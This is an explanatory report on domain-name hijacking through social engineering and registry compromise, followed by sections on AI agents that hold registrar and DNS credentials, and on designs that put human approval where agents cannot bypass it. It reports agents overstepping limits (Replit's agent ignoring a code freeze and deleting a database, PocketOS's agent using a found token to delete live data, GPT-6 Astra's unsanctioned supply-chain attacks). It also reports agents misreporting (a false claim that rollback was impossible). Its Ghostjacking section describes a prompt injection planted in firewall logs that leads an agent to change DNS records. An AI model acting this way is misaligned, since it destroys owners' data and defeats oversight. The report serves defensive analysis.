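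The thieves obtained at least one TLS certificate, but DNSSEC delayed them. Resolvers cache a domain's old signing record after someone removes it, which gave E-HAWK about 48 hours before the thieves could intercept encrypted traffic. The company recovered the name within that time because its owners knew key people at Public Domain Registry. Dijkxhoorn thought they would probably still have been waiting when Krebs published the story on 24 January if they hadn't had those contacts.

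E-HAWK's domain had no registry lock. With one, Verisign would have refused the transfer until an authorised person at OpenProvider had the lock lifted. The move between accounts would still have gone through, because it did not involve the registry. But the thieves would then also have had to persuade OpenProvider to have the lock lifted, which is a much more unusual request.

Attackers deceived employees of GoDaddy, the largest registrar, at least twice in 2020. In March they tricked one employee and changed the DNS records of escrow.com, a payment service. In November they tricked several employees and redirected traffic for cryptocurrency businesses, including the exchange Liquid and the mining service NiceHash. Krebs reported both cases, and GoDaddy acknowledged that its staff had been deceived. The customers' passwords and second factors offered no protection because the attackers used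 the employees' access.

Andrew Allemann, who writes about the domain industry, said in a comment on Krebs's e-hawk.net article that GoDaddy already telephoned its high-spending customers on a number on file and asked for a PIN before letting a domain move to another registrar. This check would not have stopped the attackers who redirected escrow.com, because they did not need to move it to another registrar.

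Attackers can also try to keep the approver from noticing a confirmation request. Bron Gondwana of the email company Fastmail described an earlier attempt in which attackers faxed the company's registrar a forged passport page and a forged company registration. They also signed up Fastmail's "hostmaster" address to large numbers of mailing lists, apparently to bury the registrar's confirmation message. Fastmail still noticed the message, which Gondwana attributed to luck.

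After the e-hawk.net theft, Vis told Krebs that OpenProvider's support engineers would in future need a colleague's approval for steps that were never meant to be part of their job. Removing the engineers' ability to take those steps would be safer, because then no caller could persuade them to override a lock.

### Telephoning Dutch helpdesks

Van Hove and colleagues tested the helpdesks of ten popular sellers of .nl domains. They registered domains with the sellers, then called, posing as a customer who had forgotten the password and had not received the reset email. The caller knew only the domain and the holder's name and email address, and tried to get a password by telephone or have the reset email sent to a different address. None of the calls succeeded.

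This is encouraging, but the researchers made only four calls, because two of the ten firms shared a helpdesk, two offered no telephone support, and three required proof of identity by email.

| Firm called | What the helpdesk wanted | How an attacker might supply it |
|---|---|---|
| B (also answers for F) | A copy of an identity card by email | With a forged card |
| G | A copy of an identity card with everything but the name hidden | With a forged card, and an easy one |
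| H | A customer number | From a stolen invoice or email |
| I | A call from the telephone number on file | By faking the caller's number |

Four refusals are weak evidence about helpdesks in general. Even if one call in four normally succeeded, four calls would all fail about 32% of the time (0.75⁴).

Ethical and legal limits also prevented the researchers from sending a fake identity card, as a criminal would have done. Seven of the ten firms relied on a copy of an identity document, sometimes with other papers, and forged documents were enough to take over domains in the campaign that CyberCX investigated. Firm I's rule was the most promising, but having the helpdesk call the customer would be safer than trusting the number on an incoming call. Van Hove and colleagues recommend such a call or a letter to the registered address.

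Seven of the ten firms told customers who had lost their second login factor to contact support, so two-factor login at those firms is only as strong as the helpdesk's checks. Only two firms made two-factor login compulsory. None supported .nl Control, so SIDN would not have called the registrant.

None of the firms told the account holder that someone had tried to get in. An attacker who fails can therefore call again and hope for a more helpful employee, while the registrant has no reason to be on guard.

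Outside the test, one firm did switch off DNSSEC for a domain without verifying who was asking. The researchers, who were the real customer, had moved the domain to their own name servers and asked how to remove an old DNSSEC record.

The results look better than those of a 2017 study of registrars and DNSSEC by Chung and colleagues. According to van Hove and colleagues' summary of that study, a caller could arrange a lot by telephone in 2017, and some providers accepted new DNSSEC keys by email without checking that the message came from the domain's owner. Registrars may well have improved, but the comparison is rough because the earlier study was about DNSSEC keys, while the Dutch calls were about getting into an account. The one unverified change in the Netherlands was to DNSSEC. The researchers also chose the Netherlands as a likely best case, and they could not test corporate registrars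 such as CSC and MarkMonitor.

### When the registry itself is compromised

The Sea Turtle group did not always have to deceive a registry's customers. Adamitis and colleagues at Talos found that the group compromised at least 40 organisations in 13 countries between January 2017 and early 2019. This total counts organisations, so it is not comparable with the 41 hijacked domains that Akiwate and colleagues counted. The main targets included foreign ministries, military bodies, intelligence agencies and energy companies. To reach them, the group broke into telecommunications firms, internet providers, registrars and one registry. The Talos researchers called the registry breach the first known compromise of a registry by spies.

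They did not name the registry, but reported that the attackers gained access connected with Amnic, the technical contact for Armenia's .am domain, and that this access would have let them hijack any .am name. Their wording doesn't make clear whether the attackers were inside Amnic or inside registrars that dealt with it.

The attackers got in by phishing or by exploiting publicly known software flaws. The researchers list seven such flaws, the oldest from 2009. They also describe how the group used one break-in to prepare for others. After compromising Netnod, the group redirected one of Netnod's server names and collected the passwords of people who administered Saudi Arabian domains. In March 2019 it targeted Cafax, a Swedish consulting firm, apparently to get back into Netnod.

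The Talos researchers recommended registry lock, with an out-of-band message before any change. They also wrote that attackers could not have redirected the domains if more national registries had offered locks. The claim is fair for intruders who come in through a registrar, but it does not hold for an intruder inside the registry.

Suppose google.com.gh had a registry lock. The lock would block updates sent over EPP, but an intruder who could write to the registry's database could bypass EPP. They could change the name servers in the record directly, or remove the lock and put it back an hour later. They could also leave the database alone and alter the copy that the registry publishes through its own name servers. A WHOIS lookup would then still show the name as locked, with the correct name servers.

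No one would telephone the approver, because the registry calls only when someone requests a change in the normal way. DNSSEC may not help, since the registry also publishes the record that identifies each domain's signing key. The registrant can only choose a registry with good security, watch for false DNS answers and keep the most important services under more than one top-level domain.

### Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa

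In September 2026, attackers compromised the national domains of Ghana (.gh), Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as). *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (Google, 6 October 2026) reported that the attackers had changed authoritative DNS records and obtained TLS certificates for several Google domains and for other organisations. Google's own systems were not involved, and Google found no fault with the certificate authorities, whose tests the attackers passed.

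Google did not explain how the attackers got in. They may have controlled the registries' databases, their name servers or something else, so we cannot tell which defences failed. But Google described the top-level domains themselves as compromised and said that every name under them was at risk.

News reports give two totals for the certificates. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) found 12, while CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* relayed a count of 32 from the Australian publication iTnews. The counts are compatible because the two publications searched differently. The Hacker News searched the public certificate logs for a small set of Google and YouTube names. iTnews compared the logs with the list of certificates that Chrome had blocked, which included certificates for other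 organisations, one of them for another large technology company.

If the 12 are all among the 32, as seems likely, the other 20 mostly belong to organisations that Google did not name. Nobody has reproduced the count of 32, but *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains*, from the German newsletter Domain Brief, independently supports the count of 12. It is based on the newsletter's own reading of the logs and lists the same seven domains and dates. The total could be higher than 32, because Google could not guarantee that it had found every affected domain.

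The 12 certificates for Google and YouTube names break down as follows:

| Top-level domain | Certificates | First appeared in the logs | Revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| .gh | 2 | 22 September | 26 September |
| .sl | 6 | 25 September | One on 26 September, five on 1 October |
| .as | 4 | 27 September | 1 October |

The attackers worked quickly. At each top-level domain, all the certificates in the table appeared within about an hour and a half.

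### Logs, revocation and CAA records

The certificate logs made these hijacks visible to outsiders. The Hacker News checked the records for three of the domains back to at least 10 September and found that every certificate except the attackers' came from Google's own certificate authority. The attackers used Let's Encrypt and ZeroSSL, so an automatic monitor could have flagged the unfamiliar issuers. The Sea Turtle attackers also typically obtained certificates from a different authority than the victim's usual one. A company that already uses Let's Encrypt would find a false Let's Encrypt certificate harder to spot.

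This kind of monitoring also works when the registry is compromised, because other organisations run the logs. It is more dependable than checking DNS records once a day. Daily checking is probably why PCH's commercial monitoring missed its hijackings.

The logs help only if someone reads them and acts fast. The quickest of the 12 revocations came about 34 hours after the certificate appeared in the logs, and the slowest took more than six and a half days. The attackers who hijacked PCH needed about an hour to collect passwords. Google has not disclosed whether anyone used the 2026 certificates to impersonate a site or read private data, but an attacker would have had plenty of time to do either.

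Revoking certificates did not stop the campaign, because revocation does not remove an intruder from a registry. Certificate authorities revoked the two .gh certificates early on 26 September, and about a day later the attackers obtained the first certificate for google.as. It is unclear who noticed first. In its post of 6 October, Google dated its discovery to the previous week, which would normally mean after 26 September, so someone else may have reported the .gh certificates.

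Google also blocked the certificates in Chrome but did not say when. *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* (Mascellino, 2026) reported Google's warning that these blocks do not reliably protect people who use other browsers. Google advised domain owners to watch the logs for all their names, including unused national ones. A company may barely remember owning a name under .as, but visitors will still trust a site there that carries its brand and a valid certificate.

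Google's other advice concerned CAA records, which are DNS entries that list the certificate authorities allowed to issue certificates for a domain. A CAA record cannot stop a hijacker who controls the DNS, because the hijacker can delete or replace it, but it becomes useful once the owner has regained control.

Certificate authorities may reuse a completed test of domain control. *Hackers hijack .gh registries*, a Ghanaian site's reprint of The Hacker News article, reports that current rules allow reuse for up to 200 days, falling to 100 days in March 2027 and 10 days in March 2029. Let's Encrypt limits reuse to 30 days and plans to cut this to seven hours by 2028. An attacker who passed Let's Encrypt's test for google.com.gh on 22 September might have been able to request another certificate as late as 22 October, long after Google had recovered the name.

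A restored CAA record closes that gap if it excludes the certificate authority the attacker used. *Hackers hijack .gh registries* (2026) reported that on 7 October all seven Google and YouTube domains had records that allowed only Google's own authority. A company that normally uses Let's Encrypt cannot exclude it so easily. Google therefore recommended records that also name the owner's account at the authority, so that requests from the attacker's account fail.

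### Are manual checks theatre?

A sceptic could call manual checks security theatre, meaning that they reassure people without stopping many attacks. OpenProvider's most senior support engineer defeated a working lock while trying to be helpful, and GoDaddy's staff gave in twice in one year. Paul Engels, whose company moves clients' domains between providers, wrote under the e-hawk.net article that one call and perhaps an email usually got his company full access to a client's account, often with an invented telephone number for the second factor. Engels had the clients' permission, but by his account the registrars hardly checked. This is one businessman's recollection, but it describes far more calls than the four in the Dutch study.

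Some evidence also suggests that manual checks work. All four Dutch helpdesks refused a caller who knew what an outsider could easily find out. In 2013 attackers changed the name servers for twimg.com, which was unlocked, but not those for twitter.com, which was locked. In 2014 the Syrian Electronic Army said that a registry lock had stopped it from redirecting facebook.com. Neither case is conclusive, and because so few names have locks, attackers have had little reason to try to deceive a registry's staff.

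In most of the failures, including those at OpenProvider and GoDaddy, deceived employees could give the attackers control of a name on their own. Registry lock does not share this weakness. If a Verisign employee wrongly lifts a lock, the name is only as exposed as an ordinary unlocked one, and the attacker still needs the registrar's access to change it. A manual check of this kind can waste time and create false confidence, but it cannot by itself give an attacker the domain. The sceptic has a strong case where support staff can reset a login or override a lock.

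Researchers could learn more by testing registries the way van Hove and colleagues tested helpdesks. They could put locks on their own domains, call as impostors, and record how often staff lifted the locks and whether anyone warned the real registrant. With the registry's consent, they could also use the forged documents and faked telephone numbers that the Dutch study had to leave out.

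## AI agents that hold operator credentials

The support staff whom attackers deceived at OpenProvider and GoDaddy could change customers' domains as part of their jobs. Companies now give AI agents similar access. Some agent tools send commands to a registrar, a DNS host or a database. The receiving service checks the credential attached to each command but usually cannot tell whether a person, a script or an agent sent it.

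### How an agent gets a credential

A user can sign in to a service and allow an AI agent to act on the account through the user's own session. Many services arrange this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. The registrar Namecheap has an MCP server whose sign-in page can offer a choice between read access and full access. If the page does not offer that choice, Namecheap gives the agent every tool, including the one that changes name servers.

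A service can also issue a token, a string of characters that works like a password but may carry limits. In *Introducing the GoDaddy Developer Platform*, Guntupalli writes that GoDaddy's newer tokens can let an agent edit DNS records without letting it buy domains, and that a customer can revoke one token without replacing the others. Sometimes the user never handles the token. Under Cloudflare's arrangement with the payment company Stripe, an agent can open a Cloudflare account, buy a domain and receive a token for the new account. Cloudflare requires a person to accept its terms of service, but the rest of the process can run without human involvement (Cloudflare, 2026).

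An agent may also find a credential that nobody meant to give it. Coding agents can usually read files on a developer's computer, and developers often leave tokens there for their scripts. In April 2026, an agent used a token from such a file to delete the database of the software company PocketOS. A list of the credentials PocketOS had issued to agents would not have included that token.

The most capable models might even break into the systems where credentials are kept. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. However, the models' cyber safeguards were off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave a head start.

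### What registrars let agents do

Several registrars now let agents manage existing domains as well as buy new ones. 101domain's *Domain MCP Server* advertises tools for editing DNS records and managing name servers. Porkbun's tools also cover transfers, DNSSEC and glue records, according to Anthropic's *Porkbun* (2026), an entry in a directory of connections for its assistant, Claude.

| Registrar | What an agent can do | Where a person comes in | Source |
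|---|---|---|---|
| Namecheap | Buy domains, change name servers and contacts, edit DNS records | Signs in and grants access; the assistant should ask before sensitive steps | Namecheap |
| GoDaddy | Buy domains, edit DNS records | Signs in or creates a token; should agree to each purchase | Guntupalli |
| Cloudflare | Open an account, buy domains, obtain a token | Accepts the terms of service; adds a payment method if there is none | Cloudflare |
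| Porkbun | Buy and transfer domains, change name servers, glue records and DNSSEC | Can limit a key to named domains | Anthropic |

These connections let an agent do what a customer can do in one account, but do not give it the EPP credential that covers all of a registrar's domain names.

Most of the confirmation steps rely on the agent to carry them out. At Namecheap, the assistant calls the purchase tool and gets back a price, the terms and a confirmation token, which it should show to the user. If the user agrees, the assistant calls the tool again with the same details, the token and the word "accept", and Namecheap charges the account. The token binds the purchase to one set of details. But Namecheap gives the token to the assistant, so the assistant could make both calls without consulting the user.

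GoDaddy requires a consent record with each purchase, giving the time of the agreement and the type of terms accepted. Guntupalli writes that these values should reflect a real acceptance, but the agent or its software fills them in. Cloudflare instructs agents to ask permission before buying, and its *Register domains wherever you build* (2026) tells developers that this responsibility "belongs in your agent's logic".

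Namecheap also offers a stronger option, a link to its own payment page, where the customer approves the purchase and pays. An agent would need control of the customer's signed-in browser to get around this. However, Namecheap advises assistants in its guide to prefer buying within the conversation. OSIR, which markets itself as an "AI-native" registrar, says it requires a step that the agent "can't skip and can't answer on its own" for purchases and other hard-to-reverse actions. This is the seller's own description, and the step's value depends on how the person answers.

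The precautions focus on spending, although a mistaken purchase usually costs little. A .com name costs $8.57 in Cloudflare's example, and Stripe by default limits an agent to $100 a month with any one provider. Redirecting a company's existing domain could expose all its incoming email, yet in Namecheap's outline of a name server change, the assistant should ask the user and then make the change with a single call, without a confirmation token.

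Adding a DNS record gets even less attention. Namecheap classes it as easy to reverse, so it is not among the steps the assistant should confirm. But one record can be enough to pass a certificate authority's test, or to verify a domain with a service such as Atlassian, as the attackers in the CyberCX case probably did. Deleting the record afterwards would not cancel the certificate or remove the attackers' administrator account.

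A registrar lock may not help either. GoDaddy says its domain API can turn the transfer lock on and off, as well as change DNS settings. GoDaddy's MCP server accepts no account credentials and can only search public data, but GoDaddy directs customers to its command-line program if they want their agents to do more. In September 2026, the test version of Cloudflare's API did not yet let agents renew domains, transfer them or change their contacts, but Cloudflare plans to add all three.

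### Error, manipulation and conflicting aims

An agent with valid credentials can take an unwanted action because it makes a mistake, because an outsider manipulates it, or because it pursues an aim its operator does not share. The usual form of manipulation is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the agent reads and treats as an instruction.

| What goes wrong with the agent | Domain counterpart | Main difference |
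|---|---|---|
| It makes a mistake | Automation error, such as a faulty script at a registrar | A script does only what someone programmed, while an agent can think of a harmful step itself |
| Outside text manipulates it | Stolen credential | The attacker never holds the credential, so replacing it does not help |
| It pursues an aim its operator does not share | Insider | One model may work for thousands of companies, so the same tendency could appear in all of them |

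Outsiders carried out the domain hijackings described so far, so the domain evidence best supports a comparison with stolen credentials. Well-documented cases of automation errors or dishonest registrar staff are harder to find. The best-documented losses involving AI agents, however, look like mistakes rather than attacks by outsiders.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform. He told the agent to freeze the code and, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), not to change any code without permission. The agent still deleted the app's database of business contacts. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

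Lemkin posted about the events publicly as they happened. In posts quoted by The Stack, he asked how anyone could use the tool for live work "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". The published accounts do not identify a particular credential. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit and used the database there, so the agent probably worked through the platform's own connection. The freeze seems to have been an instruction to the agent, with nothing in the database to enforce it.

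According to Vanlightly, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin had reason to doubt the agent by then. Tom's Hardware reports that earlier in the project he had asked it to write an apology email and found lies or half-truths in it.

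### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion of its live database to 24 April 2026. The company's founder published a detailed account the next day. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which is a separate copy of a system for testing. The deletion happened in four steps:

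1. The agent ran into a credential that did not match, and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
2. It looked for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domain names.
3. It sent Railway a single deletion command with the token.
4. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live database and its backups.

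Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. One of its written safety rules forbade destructive git commands, which alter a project's code history, unless the user asked for them. The rule did not literally apply to a Railway command, but a careful employee would have understood its purpose.

When Crane asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane calls this a confession. It fits the other facts, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, and the Replit agent had been wrong even about whether a rollback would work.

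Railway explained in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that its API carried out the deletion request because it was authenticated, as it would for any script. A customer who deleted the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the API made the deletion final immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that every token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that Railway's setup process had not made this option obvious. Both accounts may be largely right, because Abdelwahab was describing limits on where a token worked, while Crane also wanted limits on what it could do. A token limited to the live project would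 have exposed fewer systems, but could presumably still have deleted that project's database.

At first PocketOS could restore only a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people arrived at rental counters to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest. It later recovered everything, according to Abdelwahab.

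Crane now wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, and suggests having the user type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email. But an agent could type the name itself, and one with access to the user's mailbox could answer the email.

### Instructions hidden in a log

On 9 August 2026, researchers from the security firm Tenet demonstrated a technique called Ghostjacking at DEF CON, a hacker conference, showing how outside text could make a company's own agent redirect its website and email. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes a version that involves Cloudflare. The researchers hid a false security finding in a website request designed to trigger Cloudflare's firewall, which blocked the request and logged its contents. When a user asked an agent to review the log, the agent treated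 the finding as genuine and changed the domain's DNS records to fix the supposed problem. Cloudflare accepted the new records because the agent had permission to change the account.

In *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, Coker (2026) writes that the agent reports the issue as resolved, so the user might not notice the attack. Coker adds that the technique worked nine times out of ten against the coding agent Claude Code, in a setup that Cloudflare recommends.

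The number of companies at risk is less clear. Coker claims that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, but the supporting figures are the shares that use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%), a monitoring service open to a similar attack. A company can use either without giving an agent permission to change anything. A more informative figure is Tenet's count, reported by SC Media, of at least 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare setup, six of them confirmed members of the Fortune 500.

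Prompt injection, like credential theft, lets an outsider choose an action that is then carried out with a valid credential. But a new password or a second factor would not have stopped Tenet's attack, because the agent was properly logged in throughout. The malware that altered payments inside a customer's genuine banking session is a closer match. Tenet reported its findings to the three affected companies in June. It concluded that they could not fix the weakness at their end, because it comes from letting an agent read outside text and act on the same systems.

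Registry lock would not have stopped this attack either, because the agent changed records at the DNS host. But the lock could stop a manipulated agent connected to Namecheap or Porkbun from changing a locked domain's name servers.

Tenet's demonstration is the closest known example of an agent hijacking a domain. There seems to be no documented case of an AI agent hijacking or losing a critical domain in real use. Such a case could be hard to recognise because the change would come from the owner's own account. It might also go unreported, since most victims of the 2018 hijackings never spoke publicly.

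### Attacks that nobody asked for

An insider uses legitimate access for purposes the employer would forbid. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra for comparable behaviour before OpenAI released it. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which the model was asked only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and researchers watched whether it attacked anything outside the permitted limits. It did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. According to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026), the model ran supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on, in 29.2% of the simulations. It invented identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

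The institute had switched off the software that normally blocks such activity, and other AI models simulated the whole environment, so the percentage does not predict how often a deployed agent would behave this way. But AI systems had recently attacked real, out-of-bounds targets during other cybersecurity evaluations, which is why the institute ran the test.

It is debatable whether this counts as an aim the operator does not share, because the model was trying to finish its assigned task and only its methods were unauthorised. Such an agent is still a harder problem than a faulty script, because it may look for a way around any check that keeps it from finishing. PocketOS's agent did something similar on a small scale when it lacked a credential for the deletion and searched unrelated files until it found one.

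## Requiring outside approval for an agent's actions

Written safety rules did not protect PocketOS's database, because the agent found a token and Railway accepted it. A company that wants a person to approve destructive commands has to put the check where the agent cannot bypass it. The check could go in the agent's instructions or software, in a gateway between the agent and the service, or in the service itself.

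### Where to put the check

An instruction to the model is the weakest check. Lemkin told Replit's agent to freeze the code, and it deleted the database anyway. A model can misread an instruction, and text planted by an outsider can override it. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post from Amazon Web Services, recommends treating the model as "an untrusted actor" for much the same reasons.

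A check in the agent's software is harder to bypass. The model only requests a tool call, and an ordinary program carries it out. The developer can make that program wait for a person's approval before certain calls, regardless of what text the model is given. But the check covers only the tools the developer thought to include. Coding agents usually have a tool that runs any command the model writes, and a command that includes an access token can contact the service directly, without triggering the check. An agent that can write to the program's files might even remove the check.

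A gateway is a separate server that passes an agent's tool calls on to services. AWS sells one called AgentCore Gateway, and made policies for it generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Once a customer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call that the policy does not allow. In one example, an agent may process refunds below $500, but not for orders more than 90 days old. The same call produces the same result regardless of what the model has read. A rule can also depend on facts the model cannot alter, such as a customer's status in a signed login token.

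AWS calls the gateway a checkpoint "the LLM can't circumvent", but notes in the same post that it covers only traffic routed through it. The gateway also hides any tool the agent is never allowed to use, on the reasoning that an agent can't call a tool it doesn't know exists. That reasoning is less convincing for a coding agent, which can read a service's public documentation and write the command itself. PocketOS's agent contacted Railway directly, so its command would not have passed through a gateway on another route.

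A company can close most of this gap by keeping the service's credentials only in the gateway. It also has to make sure the agent cannot use its own credential to edit the gateway's policies, which it might be able to do if it administers the company's whole cloud account.

A check built into a service applies to every request, whichever route the request takes. Registry lock works this way because it is set in the registry's database, so an agent could not bypass it by finding another registrar credential. Placing a check in the service is not enough on its own, because a registrar lock is set in the same database and the registrar can remove it with its everyday credential. The check is effective only if disabling it or replacing the approvers also requires the approvers' consent.

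| Where the check is | How an agent could get past it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | Ignore or misread them | Replit's code freeze |
| Agent's software | Contact the service directly with a token, or edit the software | A program that pauses before certain tool calls |
| Gateway | Reach the service by another route, or edit the policy with an administrator's credential | AgentCore Gateway |
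| Service | Change the approvers or switch the check off, if its credential allows that | Registry lock, which does not allow it |

Many services offer no such check, which is the best argument for gateways. A company can put a gateway in front of a service it does not control and configure the gateway to refuse commands that no agent should send.

### A name server change from request to reversal

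Suppose a company's agent manages example.com, and an employee asks it to replace ns1.example.com with ns2.example.com. One design for approving the change works like this:

1. The agent sends the change to the service. Its credential lets it request a change, check on it and withdraw it, but not carry it out.
2. The service stores the request, gives it a number and replies that it is pending. The old name servers stay in place.
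3. The service writes a message to the approver from its stored copy, showing the old and new servers. If the agent gave a reason, the message labels it as the agent's own words.
4. The approver reads the message on a separate device and confirms it with a cryptographic key held there. The agent has no access to the device or the key.
5. The service checks the approval against the stored request. If they match, it makes the change and marks the number as used.
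6. The service logs the request, the approval and the records before and after, in a place where the agent's credential cannot edit them.
7. For a set period, the service keeps the old settings ready, and an approver can restore them by confirming one further message.

In step 4, the approver's device calculates a signature:

approval = Sign(*k*, request number, domain, old servers, new servers, deadline)

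Here *k* is the approver's private key. Only someone with *k* can produce the signature, but the service can check it without *k*. The check fails if anyone alters a server name after the approver has signed. It also fails if the deadline has passed, the number has already been used, or the domain's current servers have changed since then.

Suppose the agent has read a planted instruction and asks to switch the domain to the nameserver ns2.example.net. The service holds that request like any other, and the approver may notice the wrong name. If the agent finds a second token for the same account in the company's files and makes a request with it, the service holds that request too. If the agent tries to add a new approver, the service sends the request to the existing approvers. The agent could still send a hundred requests in the hope that someone approves one, so the service should allow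 only one pending change per domain.

Either the registrar or the registry could run this procedure. An agent normally has access to one customer account, so a hold at the registrar would be enough to stop the agent. A hold at the registry would also stop an intruder who has the registrar's EPP credential. EPP already has a reply for pending changes. The 2026 registry lock draft covers the hold, the deadline and the approval of one numbered update, but it lets each registry decide how to word the message and how the approver confirms. The DNS host would need a similar procedure for the records it holds.

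Reversing a change is useful mainly against mistakes. It restores the old name servers, though some resolvers will keep using the bad ones until their stored copies expire. It cannot recover passwords that a hijacker has already collected. The agent should not be able to reverse a change by itself either, because the company may have since closed its account with the old DNS provider.

### CIBA and Rich Authorization Requests

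Two published protocols can carry much of this exchange. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, defined CIBA, a way for a program to ask for someone's approval on another device. They had people in mind, such as a bank teller who needs a customer to confirm their identity by phone. With an agent, the exchange goes as follows:

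1. The agent's software, which the protocol calls the client, sends a request to a login provider and identifies the person who should approve.
2. The provider returns a reference number for the request.
3. The provider contacts that person on their own device, checks who they are and asks for a decision.
4. If the person agrees, the client receives an access token, which it presents to the service.

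The client can keep asking the provider for the result or wait for the provider to send it. These are the main fields:

| Field | Who supplies it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| login_hint | Client | Identifies the approver, for example by email address or account number |
| binding_message | Client, optional | Short text for both devices, so the person can match them |
| user_code | The person, through the client, optional | A secret that keeps strangers from sending prompts |
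| acr_values | Client, optional | The kind of login check the client would like |
| requested_expiry | Client, optional | How long the request should stay open |
| auth_req_id | Provider | The reference number, void once the client has collected the token |
| expires_in | Provider | Seconds until the reference number lapses |

The client supplies most of what the approver will see. The binding message doesn't have to describe the action. The specification's example is "W4SCT", a code that shows the person which request the prompt belongs to. Some schemes that use the protocol are stricter. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, makes the message mandatory and requires a readable statement of purpose. It builds on the OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API*, a version of CIBA for financial data and other higher-risk uses.

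The client also names the approver, so a manipulated agent could name the wrong person. The service has to check that the person who approved the action was entitled to do so. The login provider chooses how to contact the approver, and CIBA does not guarantee that the agent cannot use the approver's device or read their mailbox.

Rich Authorization Requests, or RAR, describe the action itself. OAuth, the system behind most access tokens, traditionally used broad permissions such as "read this profile". Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, added a field called authorization_details for narrower ones, such as a payment of 45 euros to a particular merchant. A request for the name server change might look like this:

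```json
{
  "type": "name_server_change",
  "actions": ["replace"],
  "identifier": "example.com",
  "remove": ["ns1.example.com"],
  "add": ["ns2.example.com"]
}
```

Only the "type" field is required. It determines which other fields may appear, and the server that issues tokens must reject a request with an unknown type or field. The standard's common fields include "actions", "identifier", "locations" for the services involved, "datatypes" for the kinds of data and "privileges" for levels of access. "Remove" and "add" are custom fields invented here, which the standard allows.

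An object in a request asks for every combination of the values in its common fields, which can surprise an approver. If it lists two actions and two kinds of data, it asks for all four combinations. Someone who wants an agent to read contacts and write photos needs two separate objects, or the agent will also be able to write contacts.

A client can send these details inside a CIBA request, but even together the two protocols do not guarantee a sound approval. Lodderstedt and colleagues leave each organisation to decide how to display the details and leave the service to enforce them. There is no standard way to test whether one request is broader than another. CIBA's reference number works only once, but the resulting token may be reusable. If the service checks only that the token is valid, an approval for ns2.example.com could authorise ns2.example.net.

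Most of these problems are easier to solve if the service, rather than the agent's software, acts as the CIBA client. The agent sends its change to the service, and the service asks the login provider for approval, using its own list of approvers and its own stored copy of the change. The token then goes to the service, so the agent never holds it.

*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a less drastic change, in which a service that receives a request without enough approval would return an error with the exact details it requires. The client would use those details to ask for approval. Because the service's description would still pass through the client, the service would have to compare the approved details with the action at the end.

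### What Auth0 documents

Auth0, a company that sells login software, combines both protocols for AI agents. Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization* describes how the agent's software asks for approval, Auth0 notifies the user, and the software collects a token once the user agrees. The structured details are optional. Auth0 prefers notifications in its phone app to email, which it considers more open to phishing and leaves off by default.

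If a customer allows approval by both phone app and email, the agent's software has some control over which is used, because it sets the request's lifetime. According to Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA*, requests that last up to five minutes go to the phone app, and longer ones, up to 72 hours, go by email. The user must still log in after following an emailed link, so access to the mailbox may not be enough to approve a request, but an agent that also controls the user's browser might complete the approval itself.

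Auth0 requires a binding message of at most 64 characters. Its sample message, "Confirm payment of 2500", omits the payee and the currency. The sample's structured details contain both, but if a developer left those details out, the user would be asked to approve the payment without seeing either.

The sample token is valid for 24 hours. Auth0 checks only that the customer has registered the "type" of the details, and tells customers that their own service must check the rest. A payment service that skipped this step could let an agent use one approval for other payments until the token expires.

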